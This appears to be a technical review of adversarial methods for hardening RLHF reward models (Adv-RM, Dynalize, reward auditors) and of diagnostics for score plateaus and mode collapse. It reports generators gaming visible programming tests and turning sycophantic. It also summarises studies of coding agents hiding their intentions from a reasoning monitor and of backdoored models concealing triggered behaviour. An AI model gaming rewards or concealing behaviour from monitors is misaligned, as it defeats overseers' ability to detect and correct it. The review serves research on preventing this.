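Unlike the plain difference, the weighted reward can separate the first response from the second. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to 16%, and to zero without the threshold.

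The last row describes the method's main weakness. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a poor response if every reward model overrates it. Their formula steers the attacker away from such responses. In their synthetic experiments, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors.

Adv-RM then keeps only the responses that beat the threshold and produce unusually high disagreement, by the standards of the starting model's own responses. It pairs each with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labels the ordinary one as preferred. The reward model trains on these pairs with the usual loss for human preferences:

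$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is 2.13 if the reward model scores the rejected response two points above the preferred one, and 0.13 if it scores it two points below. A new reward model that repeated the old one's mistakes would therefore have a large loss on the added pairs, and about 1,000 such pairs were enough to make a difference.

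No person checks these labels, so the method depends on high disagreement indicating poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Disagreement is therefore useful mainly when it is extreme, which is a reason to use it for finding attacks instead of subtracting it from the reward throughout training.

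REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang proposed in 2025, uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model, as it writes, towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. It then adds these responses to the training data. This method doesn't need a separately trained attacker. Pathmanathan and Huang reported more robust reward models on two preference datasets, with no loss of quality.

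### What it means when attacks stop

Most of Adv-RM's attacks on three published reward models succeeded, according to human judges. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attacker's response higher than the other response but a judge preferred the other one. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows ordinary over-optimisation, in which a generator trains on the target's score for three times as long as is useful.

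| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Over-optimisation, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

Each reward model had a different flaw. One overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

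The human figures come from 50 samples per method, so each is uncertain by several percentage points. On the target where Llama 405B judged 24% of the attacks successful, human judges found 83% successful, which is a reason to be cautious about outside measures. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges as well as reward models.

The researchers then trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward models and repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining. Attacks succeeded less often with each round, and after two rounds the procedure no longer worked, so they stopped. A third round would have done little more to improve the generators trained afterwards.

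An attack success rate close to zero is a form of convergence, but only relative to one method of attack. The rate could be this low because few overrated responses remain, because the remaining ones also fool the second reward model, or because the attacker's training is too weak to find them.

Training an ordinary generator on the finished reward model is therefore a better test, and Adv-RM did well on it. With real preference data, generators trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional reward model. Bukharin and colleagues round this up to three times in their introduction. In the synthetic setting, with three seeds, the gold score also declined much less after its peak.

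The peak itself was only slightly higher, however. Adv-RM would therefore help a developer who can't tell when to stop more than one who has a good outside measure and stops at the best checkpoint. Two rounds also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, because training each attacker took as much as training the final generator.

### The cost of pushing further

Bukharin and colleagues got the best generators by adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more made the results worse. They suspect that the attacks resemble each other too closely, so the reward model overfits to them. Wrong labels may also contribute. Human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, and training on each unconfirmed attack pushes the reward model to give a lower score to a response that may be no worse than the other one in its pair. The share of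 unconfirmed attacks could grow in later rounds, as real flaws become harder to find.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, varied the strength of adversarial training directly. They studied reward models together with two kinds of search model, since all of them score texts. Their attacks are automatic edits, such as swapped words, altered characters or an inserted sentence on another subject. For most kinds of edit, they added a penalty whenever an edited text $y'$ outscored the original $y$:

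$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(x,y')-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength. A separate method shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and the size of the shift sets its strength. The combined version uses all of these.

At medium strength, the combined training made a 3-billion-parameter reward model harder to fool, though how much depended on the attack:

| Attack | Success, no adversarial training | Success, combined training |
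|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps that a second language model proposes | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The combined training included no examples of the third attack. That attack still succeeded almost every time, but it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. These success rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits.

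They then trained 8-billion-parameter generators on three reward models: one with no adversarial training, one at medium strength and one at high strength. The high-strength reward model had the highest loss of the three on held-out preference pairs. Tamber and colleagues had chosen the medium setting of each separate method to minimise held-out loss, using the smaller model. This helps explain why the high-strength model had a higher loss than the medium one, but not why its loss was also higher than that of the model with no adversarial training.

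The generators hardly reflected this difference. Gemini 3 Flash compared their responses to 1,774 prompts, at two strengths of KL penalty:

| Comparison | KL penalty | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium against no adversarial training | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium against no adversarial training | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High against no adversarial training | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
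| High against no adversarial training | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium against high | 0.01 | 45.6% | 11.0% | 43.4% |
| Medium against high | 0.02 | 42.1% | 14.7% | 43.2% |

Both adversarially trained reward models gave significantly better generators than the plain one. Medium strength did better than high strength at one KL penalty and worse at the other, but neither difference was significant, and the larger was about one standard error.

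The penalty formula suggests why a larger $w$ makes the reward model worse at ranking ordinary responses. The penalty is meant to keep edits from raising the score, and a model that gave every text the same score would never incur it but couldn't rank anything. Similarly, an R1 penalty strong enough to prevent collapse in BigGAN also made the images worse.

Held-out loss evidently doesn't capture everything that matters in a reward model. The high-strength model did worse than the plain one on ordinary pairs but was better to train a generator on, presumably because it was harder to exploit. Going from medium to high strength made results on ordinary pairs measurably worse and brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because the extra robustness roughly cancelled out the lower accuracy.

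### An auditor beside a frozen reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a second network, the auditor, to recognise responses that exploit the reward model. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, not just its score, and outputs the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good.

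In the first stage, the auditor trains against an attacker. The attacker's reward is $R+0.5\log A$ minus a KL penalty, which favors responses that score high without being flagged by the auditor. After 200 steps, the auditor updates only while its average $A$ for the attacker's recent responses is above 0.5, meaning that it is failing to detect them. The music study used a similar rule, training the online reward model only after it fell behind.

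In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues froze the auditor too and trained an ordinary generator on

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is 2 for most tasks and 3 for programming. In a test where genuine and exploitative responses both had high scores, $A$ averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. With $\gamma=2$, responses with those values keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula makes sense only if rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a factor below 1 would raise it.

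Beigi and colleagues compared this with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on their own attacker's responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Gaming | Held-out tests passed |
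|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining removed much of the reward hacking, but a good deal remained. Adv-RM was the weaker of the two retrained versions, which is consistent with its reliance on disagreement between reward models to find adversarial examples. If two reward models learned from people who liked being agreed with, both may overrate sycophantic responses, and Adv-RM could miss the error because the models agree.

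Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's lead to the fact that it works throughout training, whereas they consider retraining a one-time fix that the generator can get around. But their auditor is frozen in the second stage, so it is a one-time fix too. Its access to the reward model's activations and its longer contest with the attacker are more likely explanations. Beigi and colleagues also checked the auditor's positive examples against the true measure for each task, which gave it information that an ordinary reward model lacks.

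The paper compares different replay buffer sizes, which the earlier studies of online reward models did not do. Gaming fell from 25.0% with 250 stored responses to 21.5% with 500 and 18.4% with 1,000, but only to 18.1% with 2,000. The experiments used three seeds, but the paper doesn't show the variation between them.

An auditor helps less against kinds of hacking it wasn't trained on. In a separate set of runs, plain PPO led to gaming in 61.3% of cases. An auditor trained on programming cut this to 19.6%, while one trained only on sycophancy cut it to 48.2%. Transfer between sycophancy and excessive length was much better.

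### Whether hacking returns after retraining

The most direct test of retraining comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, which appeared in October. Their method, Dynalize, corrects the reward while the generator trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the generator's recent responses with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one to a list of penalties. A smaller language model then checks every response against the list, $\mathcal{B}_t$:

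$$r_t(x,y)=R(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y)$$

Here $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty leaves the list once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter generator for 200 steps on counselling replies and on short stories. They measured quality with an outside benchmark for each task.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
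|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In training with the reward model alone, the reward score rose throughout, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. About 60% of the counselling replies came to start with the same word, and almost all the stories came to share one theme, whatever the prompt. Dynalize reduced this repetition but did not eliminate it, and its benchmark scores also fell slightly from their peaks.

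The penalties identified what the counselling reward model got wrong, so Baldo and colleagues used them to retrain it. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and the rejected response triggered at least one. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%.

A new generator trained on the retrained reward model again improved on the benchmark and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found mostly different habits. Retraining had apparently suppressed many of the known hacks, and the new generator had learned others.

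This doesn't contradict Adv-RM's results, since Bukharin and colleagues found only that retraining delays reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues also ran only one round and used no dedicated attacker. Their preferred responses had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If some of these scored high because of a flaw not yet on the list, training on the new pairs would have strengthened it.

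### Could the hacking become better hidden?

Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and a reward model that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect, rather than on good outputs. Their survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

Two related studies show that training can hide bad behaviour. Baker and colleagues used a language model to monitor the reasoning of coding agents. When the monitor's verdicts became part of the reward, the agents could learn to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning while still hacking the reward. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and found that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better and conceal the behaviour. Neither study retrained a reward model on overrated outputs, so they don't show that doing so would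 hide bad behaviour too.

Adv-RM's falling attack success doesn't show that the reward model is sound, because the attacker relies on a second reward model and would also fail if the remaining hacks fooled both.

Dynalize's retraining test supports part of the objection, because hacking came back in new forms that the retrained reward model missed. But those forms weren't well hidden from checks outside the training loop. The benchmark score fell, and a language model could describe the new habits after reading a few dozen responses.

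The programming results from Beigi and colleagues are evidence against the objection. Their generator received a higher reward when the auditor judged its programs genuine, so deceiving the auditor would have raised its reward. Yet it passed slightly more held-out tests than the generator trained with plain PPO. Its pass rate on those tests should have fallen if it had merely switched to a subtler way of gaming the visible tests.

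Counselling, stories and general conversation have no such tests, and the evidence there comes mostly from language-model judges. Llama 405B failed to recognise most of the attacks on one reward model, so a judge could mistake a well-hidden hack in these tasks for an improvement.

Wang and colleagues recommend anchoring the process in human preferences from outside the loop, or making the two models compete rather than just adapt to each other. Old preference data is probably not enough. Baldo and colleagues kept all 30,000 original pairs, which reflected clinical psychologists' judgements, and the hacking still returned. Those pairs contain no judgements of behaviours that the generator developed later. New judgements of its current responses could fill that gap, but collecting them every round would give up much of the saving that makes automatic attacks attractive.

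## Measurements that tell a sound plateau from a degenerate one

New human judgements are the most direct check on a generator whose score has stopped rising, but they are expensive. Several cheaper measurements can narrow down the cause first, and most need only saved copies of the generator and the reward model.

### Causes of a flat score curve

A plateau is sound if the generator has come to match the reference outputs. Besides the causes already mentioned, a plateau may be degenerate because the generator has collapsed onto a few outputs, or because all outputs for the same prompt now get the same reward, which leaves reinforcement learning no signal to learn from.

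Each cause should produce different readings:

| Cause | Score differences within a prompt | Accuracy of a newly trained classifier | Variety within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator matches the reference | Small | About 50% | Like the reference |
| Reward model scores all generated outputs near 0 | Small | High | Any |
| Reward model gives everything the same score | None | Usually above 50% | Any |
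| Generator has collapsed | Small or none | High if it sees several responses at once | Low |
| Rewards tie for another reason | None | Any | Any |
| KL penalty balances the reward | Often large | Above 50% | Closer to the starting model's |

The causes can overlap. A generator that always gives the same response to a prompt, for example, also receives identical rewards for it.

### Identical scores in GRPO

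GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. These are the advantages for four invented groups of four responses:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
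|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.14 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.899, 0.900, 0.900, 0.901 | 0.0007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last two rows the formula gives 0/0, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever the generator's weights. If there is a KL penalty, it is the only term left in the gradient, and it pulls the generator back towards the starting model.

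The second row shows that the signal keeps its full size as scores converge, until they are exactly equal. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports instead that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards. But its formula for the variance of the advantages fits a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

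Exact ties are common when the reward is a pass/fail result or a verdict, as in the RARO run where every verdict became a tie. A reward model that outputs a continuous score rarely produces exact ties unless the responses are identical or the computer rounds the scores. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every score between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to 1.

Developers can measure the problem directly by logging the share of prompts whose responses don't all receive the same reward, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines as $\eta_R$. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) instead logged the share of prompts whose responses all received the same reward, while training three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with a fixed answer checker in place of a reward model. That share grew during training, most of all for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

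Ghosh and colleagues interpret this growth as a sign that the generator was concentrating on fewer responses. However, with a pass-or-fail reward, ties also become more common when the generator simply improves. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that four independent attempts all get the same reward rises from 12.5% to 66%, even though the attempts could all be different correct solutions. Logging all-pass and all-fail prompts separately, and checking whether the passing responses differ, would help distinguish these two explanations.

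*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists remedies for tied groups. DAPO replaces them with new samples, GRESO tries to predict and skip them, and RL-ZVP builds a substitute signal from each token's entropy. These methods keep the updates going, but they can make a score curve harder to interpret. If a developer plots only the groups that DAPO keeps, prompts drop out of the average once the generator always solves them, so the curve can stay flat while the generator improves.

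### Why final scores may not be comparable

Reward models that learn from pairs of responses usually treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of which response people prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Adding a constant, such as 5, to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so training doesn't determine that constant, and it can differ between prompts.

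Suppose two reward models score the same three responses, and a researcher plots $\sigma(r)$ so that the values fall between 0 and 1.

| Response | First model, $r$ | First model, plotted | Second model, $r$ | Second model, plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.4 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Y | −0.9 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Z | −0.4 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Mean | | 0.30 | | 0.90 |

The second model's scores are the first model's plus 3.2. Both models rank the responses identically and predict that people would prefer Z to X 73% of the time. GRPO would compute the same advantages from either set of $r$ scores, even though one curve ends at 0.3 and the other at 0.9.

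The scale of the scores can vary too. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the two scores should ideally differ by 1, and if they do so 88% of the time, by 2. But preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so a reward model that has memorised those judgements can keep lowering its training loss by widening the differences. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this in two 3-billion-parameter reward models. The distance between the models' internal representations of preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training. The weights that turn these representations into a score stayed about the same overall size, so the score differences tended to grow as well.

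A larger reward model can usually fit its training pairs more confidently, so its scores may spread further apart. The scale of the scores matters when there is a KL penalty, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best generator as halving the penalty. GRPO removes this scale when it divides by the scores' standard deviation.

Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the average score in each training batch towards zero, to curb extreme scores and make reward models more robust. The penalty also removes the overall constant, but constants for individual prompts can still differ. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes those as well. Reporting how often the generated response scores higher than the reference removes both the constants and the scale.

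In GAPO's adversarial phase, the reward model trains on labels of 1 and 0, which fixes the constant. But its score estimates where a response came from, and that score depends on the mix of training examples and on how well the model detects its own generator's responses. Two such reward models can therefore give different average scores to equally good generators.

### Where a spread of scores comes from

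When curves end at different heights, the difference can come from the reward models, the seeds or the prompts. To isolate the reward models, a researcher can have all of them score the same saved responses. If one scores those responses at 0.2 and another at 0.95, the difference cannot come from the generator.

Measuring the effect of seeds requires repeating the same design with different seeds and comparing the runs on one outside measure. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value with ten. The market study, with ten seeds, therefore gives a much more precise estimate of the variation than the music study, with three.

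Prompts differ in difficulty, so score curves from different prompts can separate even with the same generator and reward model. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over the 108 prompts in GAPO's IFEval test set has a standard error of about 0.03. Using the same prompts for every run removes most of the remaining difference. The choice of prompts could plausibly explain GAPO's spread only if the curves came from different kinds of prompts or from very few prompts.

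### Testing with a newly trained classifier

When an online reward model has 50% accuracy, the generator may be perfect, or the reward model may have stopped working. To help tell which, a new classifier can be trained on some of the reference outputs and the generator's current outputs, then tested on the rest.

With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

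where $d$ is the distance between the two distributions, as measured in the earlier example with outputs A, B and C. The early generator, at a distance of 0.6, would allow a new classifier to reach 80% even if the online reward model gave everything 1/2. The formula also works in reverse. A new classifier that is right 70% of the time on held-out outputs shows that $d$ is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 outputs of each kind, that error is about one percentage point.

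A result near 50% is less conclusive, because the classifier may be too small or have too little data. The classifier may also miss a generator that always gives the same response to a given prompt, since that response can look normal on its own. A classifier that takes several responses to the same prompt at once, as PacGAN's reward model takes several images, should detect the repetition.

High accuracy rules out a match with the reference distribution as the reason the curve went flat, but it doesn't prove that the generator's outputs are bad. Arjovsky and Bottou's new reward models reached 100% accuracy even against a generator whose images looked good, and in text, a punctuation habit might be enough to distinguish the outputs from the reference samples.

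The test outputs must be new to the classifier. BigGAN's reward model had memorised many of its training images, so its accuracy on those images would have hidden its weakness. Repeating the test at several checkpoints also helps, since the AUC in the market study fell almost to chance and then rose again.

### Scoring every generator with every reward model

The usual score curve compares each generator only with the reward model from the same point in training. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) instead compared 20 saved generators with 20 saved reward models from one run of an image GAN. It measured how often each reward model misclassified generated and reference images, so a reward model couldn't look strong by calling everything fake. An error rate of 0.5 means the reward model does no better than chance.

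The average error rate against all 20 reward models rose during training, in line with a separate measure of image quality. Olsson and colleagues also tried a rating system like the one used in chess, which worked even when they left out many pairings.

Two tables of invented numbers show how the method distinguishes steady progress from cycling. They give the mean score of each generator's outputs, and each reward model is optimal for the generator saved at the same time. In the first table, the generator's proportions of outputs A, B and C start at 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, move to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55, and end at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The reference proportions are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

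| Steady progress | Early reward model | Middle reward model | Late reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early generator | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Middle generator | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Late generator | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

In the second table, the generator produces only A, then only B, then only A again.

| Cycling | Early reward model | Middle reward model | Late reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
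| Early generator | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Middle generator | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Late generator | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With steady progress, the scores rise down every column, so all three reward models score later generators higher. With cycling, the late generator scores no higher than the early one under any of them. Scores are comparable only within a column, because different reward models can score the same outputs differently. In the first table, for example, the early generator scores higher under the late reward model than under the early one.

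Checkpoints saved at regular intervals can miss a cycle. If the developer in the second table had saved only the first, third and fifth rounds, every saved generator would have produced only A, every score would have been 0.33, and the run would have looked settled. Saving more often or at irregular intervals reduces this risk.

The method needs no further training. Gu and colleagues plotted sixteen points for GAPO, so they could have used sixteen saved reward models to score sixteen sets of responses. The main weakness, which Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, is that their reward models score one output at a time, so a generator with little variety can do well. Olsson and colleagues also offer no theory of when a reward model's scores are valid for a generator it never trained against. Error rates from different sets of models aren't comparable.

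### The duality gap

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, turned the definition of an equilibrium into a measurement. Let $M(q,D)$ be half the original GAN objective, for a generator with distribution $q$ and a reward model $D$. The duality gap is

$$\text{gap}(q,D) = \max_{D'} M(q,D') - \min_{q'} M(q',D)$$

The first term is the result when the current generator faces the best possible reward model, and the second is the result when the current reward model faces the best possible generator. Their difference, the gap, is the total that the two models could gain if each changed while the other stayed fixed. It is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium. If both models have unlimited capacity, the gap is at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reference and generated distributions.

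In the example with A, B and C, the gap distinguishes states whose mean scores are almost the same:

| Generator | Reward model | Mean score | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 1/2 for everything | 0.50 | 0 |
| Later generator | Best possible | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Early generator | 1/2 for everything | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Produces only A | 1/2 for everything | 0.50 | 0.22 |

In real training, nobody can find the best opponents exactly, so Grnarova and colleagues approximate them by copying the current models and training each copy against its fixed opponent for a set number of steps. They use separate data for the original training, the copies and the final measurement, so that memorisation doesn't distort the result.

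In tests on points drawn from known clusters, the final gap was 0.04 for a run that covered all eight clusters of a ring and 13 for an unstable run that covered only two. In a third experiment, a generator of handwritten digits ended up producing only one digit. Its gap curve was flat, like a healthy one, but stayed clearly above zero, so the level of the curve matters as well as its shape.

A large estimate is more informative than a small one, because if the extra training finds a better opponent, the true gap is at least as large as the estimate, apart from sampling error. But the training may fail to find a better opponent even when one exists. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gradients can be zero at states that aren't equilibria. The copies then stay where they started, and the estimated gap is close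 to zero, possibly even for a collapsed generator. Sidheekh and colleagues add a little random noise to the copies' weights before training them, which usually moves them off such a point.

For a language model, the second term takes far more compute than the first. The first requires only training a new reward model, much like the classifier test, while the second requires a full reinforcement learning run against a frozen reward model at every checkpoint. Grnarova and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute because it picks the best opponents from saved copies. In the cycling table, this version would show that the late generator could raise its score from 0.33 to 1.00 by switching to the middle generator's output. In the table of steady progress, no saved generator beats the late one under the late reward model. This version can't find an opponent unlike any that the run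 has already produced.

The first term alone can track the generator's quality better than the full gap does. For one image GAN without regularisation, the first term had a correlation of 0.88 with FID, compared with 0.32 for the full gap. The full gap depends on both models, and Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the reward model was getting worse.

Many language-model systems also give the two players objectives that aren't exact opposites, for example by adding a KL penalty for the generator. There is then no single quantity $M$, but a researcher can still measure separately how much each player could gain. Farnia and Ozdaglar measured this for the generator by freezing the reward model of a trained GAN.

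### Variety at the same level of quality

A generator can meet every requirement and still have collapsed, so an evaluation needs to measure variety as well as quality. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes one measure for each. α-precision is the share of generated outputs that fall in the region holding most of the reference outputs, and β-recall is the share of reference outputs that fall in the region holding most of the generated ones. A collapsed generator with good outputs has high α-precision and low β-recall. A third measure, authenticity, falls when the generator copies its training data.

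These regions depend on a numerical representation of each output, and an unusual output can distort them. For a language model, it may be simpler to sample many responses to one prompt and count the distinct ones, or estimate their number with the birthday-paradox test.

The variety of the trained generator and the starting model should be compared at equal quality, because a generator can look more varied by producing more nonsense. One way is to adjust the starting model's sampling temperature until its quality matches the trained generator's, as in the comparison of text GANs by Caccia and colleagues. Another is to discard failed responses and count how many of, say, the first 100 passing responses are distinct. If the trained generator has less variety at the same quality, training has narrowed it in a way that a lower temperature doesn't explain.

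An outside measure can show that a generator has hacked the reward, but it can also level off while the generator is still improving. When Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on drawings of apples, a distance based on a classifier of house numbers stopped improving at iteration 1,300, although the drawings kept getting better.

The timing of changes also helps distinguish a sound plateau from a degenerate one. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the training and held-out rewards so that each ran from 0 at the start to 1 at its fitted plateau. With groups of four responses, the held-out reward lagged behind the training reward in two of their three models. They call this a sign of reward hacking. But the same kind of answer checker produced both rewards, so the lag is stronger evidence that the generator's progress didn't fully carry over to new problems. They also suggest comparing the reward with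 the generator's entropy, and they worry more if entropy falls while the reward is still rising than if it starts to fall after the plateau.

### Collapse without an adversary

A generator that loses variety during adversarial training hasn't necessarily lost it because of the reward model's updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the average reward is enough. They consider a generator that chooses among a fixed set of outputs, with a separate adjustable number for each. If $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, exact gradient training changes the ratio between two outputs at the rate

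$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

An above-average output gains more if it is already common. Two equally good outputs can therefore drift apart as long as worse ones remain.

Suppose a frozen reward model gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, and training starts from the later generator in the earlier example. With no KL penalty, no sampling noise and a learning rate of 0.1, the equation gives approximately:

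| Step | A | B | C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 170 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 770 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.991 |
| 3,150 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 18,900 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

After step 770, the score rises by less than 0.01, so the curve looks flat. Over the same period, B loses almost two-thirds of its share, although it is exactly as good as A.

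Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If every output has the same reward, all the $a_i$ are zero and the equation predicts no change. Sampling noise can still make the proportions drift, and the reward does not correct the drift. Sinha and colleagues also claim that a KL penalty doesn't change the result, but the equation has no penalty term. As noted at the beginning, the best generator under a penalty weights each output by $\pi_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model.

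Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that the objective matters in practice. On three kinds of reasoning problem with many valid answers, language models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty produced 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers, averaged over five seeds. When they divided each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group, so that common answers no longer had an advantage, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. Only the reward calculation changed, and neither version had an adversary. They don't report the untrained models' coverage alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much variety ordinary GRPO removed.

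A swinging score is weak evidence of cycling between two players, because scores can also oscillate without an adversary. Ghosh and colleagues simulated a generator that chose among eight responses with fixed rewards. They trained it with momentum, using samples from a copy of the generator that they refreshed only occasionally. When the copy was too old, the updates overshot and the score swung around its final value. For their settings, their formula gives a limit of about 5.6 steps between refreshes.

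To separate these causes, a developer can save both models when the score levels off, then continue training in two branches, one where the reward model keeps updating and one where it is frozen. Both branches use the same learning rate, KL penalty and prompts, and each runs with several seeds.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both branches lose variety at a similar rate | The retraining isn't needed to explain the loss |
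| Only the online branch loses variety or returns to earlier outputs | Retraining the reward model contributes to the problem |
| Only the frozen branch loses variety | The online reward model was protecting variety, as in the music study |

The frozen branch is harder to interpret because its generator may narrow onto outputs that the reward model overrates. BigGAN collapsed immediately when its reward model was frozen. An outside measure of quality and variety helps identify the cause. If the frozen branch keeps producing good outputs but fewer kinds of them, the reward-maximising objective is the likelier cause. If quality falls too, the generator is probably exploiting the reward model's errors.

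Gu and colleagues had already trained one generator with a frozen reward model and another adversarially, with GAPO. They could have sampled several responses per prompt from each, at a temperature above zero, to see whether the GAPO generator's responses were less varied. But the two runs may have used different kinds of reward model, so the comparison would not have isolated the effect of retraining the reward model.
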